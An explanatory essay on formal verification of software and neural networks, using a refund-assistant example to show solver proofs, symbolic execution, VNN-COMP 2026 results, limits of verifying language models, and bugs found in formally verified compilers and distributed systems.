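To check a program with a solver, a developer writes three kinds of constraint: assumptions about the inputs, what the program does with them, and the opposite of the property it should have. If some values satisfy all the constraints, the solver can return "sat" (satisfiable), and those values give a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. If no values satisfy them all, it can return "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and the property holds for every input the assumptions allow. The solver can also run out of time and return "unknown", in which case a counterexample may or may not exist.

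For the refund assistant, let r₁ and r₂ be two refunds to the same customer. The constraints are

- r₁ > 0 and r₂ > 0 (assumptions)
- r₁ ≤ 100 and r₂ ≤ 100 (the code's checks)
- r₁ + r₂ > 100 (the opposite of the property)

One solution is r₁ = 60 and r₂ = 60. The solver finds such a pair just as easily if customers may ask for up to $10,000, whereas testing 100 random pairs from that range would almost certainly miss the flaw.

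Suppose the developers repair the code so that it adds the earlier refund before it compares the total with $100. This adds the constraint

r₁ + r₂ ≤ 100

which contradicts the last line of the list. The answer is now "unsat", so the developers have a proof for every pair of amounts without running a single test.

But if they had described the original, faulty code with only one request, the constraints would have been r₁ > 0, r₁ ≤ 100 and r₁ > 100, which no number satisfies. The solver would have "proved" the faulty code safe, but the proof would be valid only for customers who make only one request.

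A description with two requests can mislead the developers in the same way. If the repaired code stores only the most recent refund, it passes the two-request check. But a customer could still receive refunds of $60, $40 and $60, a total of $160, because each consecutive pair adds up to exactly $100.

To cover any number of requests, the developers can check a single step. Let t be the total paid so far and r the next refund. They ask the solver for values with

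t ≤ 100, t + r ≤ 100 and t + r > 100

The middle constraint is the check in the code that stores the full total. The solver returns "unsat", so a payment can never push the total past the limit. The total starts at zero and blocked requests don't change it, so it stays within the limit however often the customer asks. For the code that stores only the last refund, the same question has a solution, such as a total of $100, a last refund of $40 and a new one of $60.

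The developers don't need to know anything about the language model for this proof, because r stands for any amount the model might propose, including one that someone has persuaded it to offer. However, the proof assumes that the code finishes one request before it starts the next. If two $60 requests arrive at the same moment, the code may compare both with a total of zero and pay both.

### Deriving the constraints from the code

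Developers who write constraints by hand can describe the program they meant to write instead of the one they wrote. Symbolic execution avoids this by deriving the constraints from the code. A tool runs the program with symbols in place of numbers. Wherever the program could go two ways, the tool follows both and records the condition for each. The solver then tries to find an input that meets all the conditions along a path, or to prove that no input can take that path.

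The original refund check has two paths, one for r ≤ 100 and one for r > 100, and the solver might return $60 and $150 as test inputs. These are the two tests that gave the line full coverage and still missed the flaw. To find it, the developers must also give the tool the property that refunds total at most $100 and let it run the check twice. On the path where the code pays both requests, the conditions are r₁ ≤ 100 and r₂ ≤ 100. With the added condition r₁ + r₂ > 100, which violates the property, the solver can return the case of the customer who asks for $60 twice.

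The difficulty is that paths multiply. Each request doubles their number, so n requests give

2ⁿ paths

Ten requests with two possible outcomes each give 1,024 paths, and 30 give more than a billion. A loop that can repeat any number of times gives an unlimited number of paths. Tools discard impossible paths and merge similar ones, but they often still have to stop after a set number of steps. Whoever sets that number is guessing how many steps it takes to reach a failure. The tool also needs a description of anything outside the code, such as the payment service, and that description can be wrong.

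### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, so a solver can search it for counterexamples. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe local robustness as the most widely studied property. For a picture x₀ that the network labels correctly, it requires that

for every picture x within a distance ε of x₀, the network gives x the same label

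Unlike a failed attack, a proof of this property shows that no adversarial example exists within that distance.

Many networks are built from neurons called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. If we knew which neurons output zero, the rest would be linear arithmetic. But a network with n such neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Reluplex, a solver published in 2017, extended a standard method for linear constraints and considered a neuron's two cases separately only when it had to. The Reluplex paper also proved that the problem is NP-complete, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that a method that always reaches an answer may therefore need exponential time.

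An early test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

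Much of the improvement comes from calculating bounds instead of exact values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The network calculates

y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂

Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so simple interval arithmetic puts z between −4 and 4. Because x₂ cancels out, z actually lies between −2 and 2. The calculated range is too wide, but it includes every value z can take.

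Suppose the property is that z never exceeds 3. This is true, but the interval calculation can't prove it. The verifier can then split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, y₁ is at most 2 and y₂ at most 1, so z is at most 3. If x₂ is between −1 and 0, the bounds on y₁ and y₂ swap, so z is again at most 3, which proves the property. Verifiers can also split on whether a neuron is on or off. CROWN, a more careful method, needs no split here because it expresses its bounds in terms of the original inputs, which makes x₂ cancel.

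### What the best verifiers can solve

The main track of the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to 138 million.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Answered by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
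| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the questions about VGG16 allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have a harder architecture to bound, of the same kind that language models use, and the people who set the questions about them had removed the easy ones. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new network.

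The sets of inputs can also be very small. One benchmark checks whether a robot's classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for that range doesn't cover a camera that someone has knocked sideways. Developers still choose the kind and size of change, as they do when they write an ordinary test.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. The winner gave one, and Agate, a new tool, gave 955, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 answers, had no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

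The organisers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it. They reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. But the people who set the questions had already removed most of the ones with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT had ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

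### How far this is from large language models

Researchers can so far verify only pieces of language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies the simpler networks that researchers substitute for parts of a language model to see what it is computing. Ladner and Althoff wanted to prove that a substitute stays close to the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. They checked each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about single attention layers, which pass information between words, in GPT-2. The version of this 2019 model it uses has 124 million parameters, and large open-weight models now have thousands of times as many.

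Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They tried two ways of splitting the work between two graphics processors. The first nearly halved peak memory but gave much looser bounds on deeper networks. The second left the bounds unchanged and used 34–39% less memory on wide networks.

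The number of possible texts is another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try every text in the worst case. It argues that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar. Someone has to define that set, and an unexpected request may lie outside it.

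The competition's sentence classifiers show a more modest use. A large model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny network classifies it, for example by whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks a box of numbers around a sentence and its paraphrases. The winning verifier proved 418 of the boxes safe and found counterexamples in the other 662. Such a network could serve as a filter for a larger system, but the proof doesn't cover the model that produces the numbers, and some points in a box may match no real sentence.

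### Checking answers and actions against a policy

Developers can also check a language model's output instead of verifying the model itself. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes a method for chatbots in which a language model translates the rules in a policy document into a language that solvers can process. The model then translates questions and answers into the same language, so that a solver can check whether an answer agrees with the policy.

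The solver's logic is exact, but the translation may be wrong. Suppose the shop's policy reads "customers may receive a refund of up to $100". A model could translate this as a limit on each refund or on the total. With the first translation, the solver would report that two $60 refunds to the same customer comply, even if the shop meant to limit the total.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that language models usually write valid formulas, but the formulas often have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark of planning problems, GPT-4o got the meaning right 24.8% of the time, and the best specially trained model did so 34.2% of the time. No study in the survey reported an error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks. These figures don't measure the error rate of a policy checker today, because current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and a planning problem differs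 from a refund policy.

Even a fairly low error rate matters when a policy has many rules. If a model translates each rule correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 rules of a policy right is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

A solver can help check the translation. *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation* (2025) uses one to test whether a model's constraints are equivalent to a correct reference version. For the refund policy, the solver would look for a case that one version allows and the other forbids, and could return two refunds of $60. A shop has no reference version, but it could compare two separate translations and ask a manager about any case where they differ. If both translations contain the same mistake, the comparison will not reveal it.

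*MANTRA* (2026) applies a similar comparison to agents. One set of constraints states what an agent's actions must satisfy, such as checking the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker to collect an order. A second set describes how the agent's tools work and when the agent may use them. The solver searches for a sequence of actions that one set accepts and the other rejects. Someone then has to decide which set is wrong. The search covers only sequences up to a fixed length, and it can't reveal a rule missing from both sets.

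Translation matters less when an action already consists of numbers. When the refund assistant proposes an amount, the shop's code can add it to the customer's total without interpreting a sentence. But a rule such as "be considerate to upset customers" has no obvious translation, so developers may be tempted to check only the rules that are easy to formalise.

### Faults outside the proof

Tests of programs that came with proofs show which faults remain. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

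One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Yang and colleagues found bugs that made it produce wrong code, but these were in its "unproved parts". According to a passage from their paper quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), the bugs they found in the middle section of every other compiler were absent from CompCert. The total of 325 bugs covers all the compilers, not just CompCert. Csmith couldn't generate programs with strings, decimal numbers or recursion, so the comparison provides little evidence about those features.

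Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The layer connecting verified code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| The verification tools | 3 |
| The specification | 2 |
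| The verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for faults in the protocols, the rules the computers use to agree. Mature systems without proofs have many such faults, so the proofs seem to have prevented a difficult kind of bug. However, three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers may have missed some faults.

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer came from mistaken assumptions about its surroundings. One server crashed when a client's request didn't arrive in a single piece. Another was written as if the network never duplicated messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. In a third case, code generated from a verified program ran out of memory when a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover running out of memory.

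The two specification bugs show that a proof can also succeed because the specification requires too little. In one system, the code carried out each request only once, but the specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. The other bug was a check that in effect compared a value with itself, so it could never fail.

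The repaired refund code could have the same gap. If a customer asks for $40 once and the network delivers the request twice, the code pays $80. The total is below $100, so the proof still holds even though the shop has paid $40 too much.

A proof about a design gives even less protection to code that people write by hand from that design. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing tools, describes faults in programs based on Raft, a protocol with a formal specification. The specification covers the core of the protocol, but the programs also depend on their developers' assumptions about everything else.

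Developers can look for gaps in a specification by deliberately breaking the program and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, either the change was harmless or the specification doesn't require what they broke. Fonseca and colleagues built one tool that does this by disabling pieces of code, and others that duplicate messages and interrupt writes to disk. Together they detect 13 of the 16 bugs the researchers had found before designing the tools, so the figure doesn't show how many unfamiliar bugs the tools would catch.
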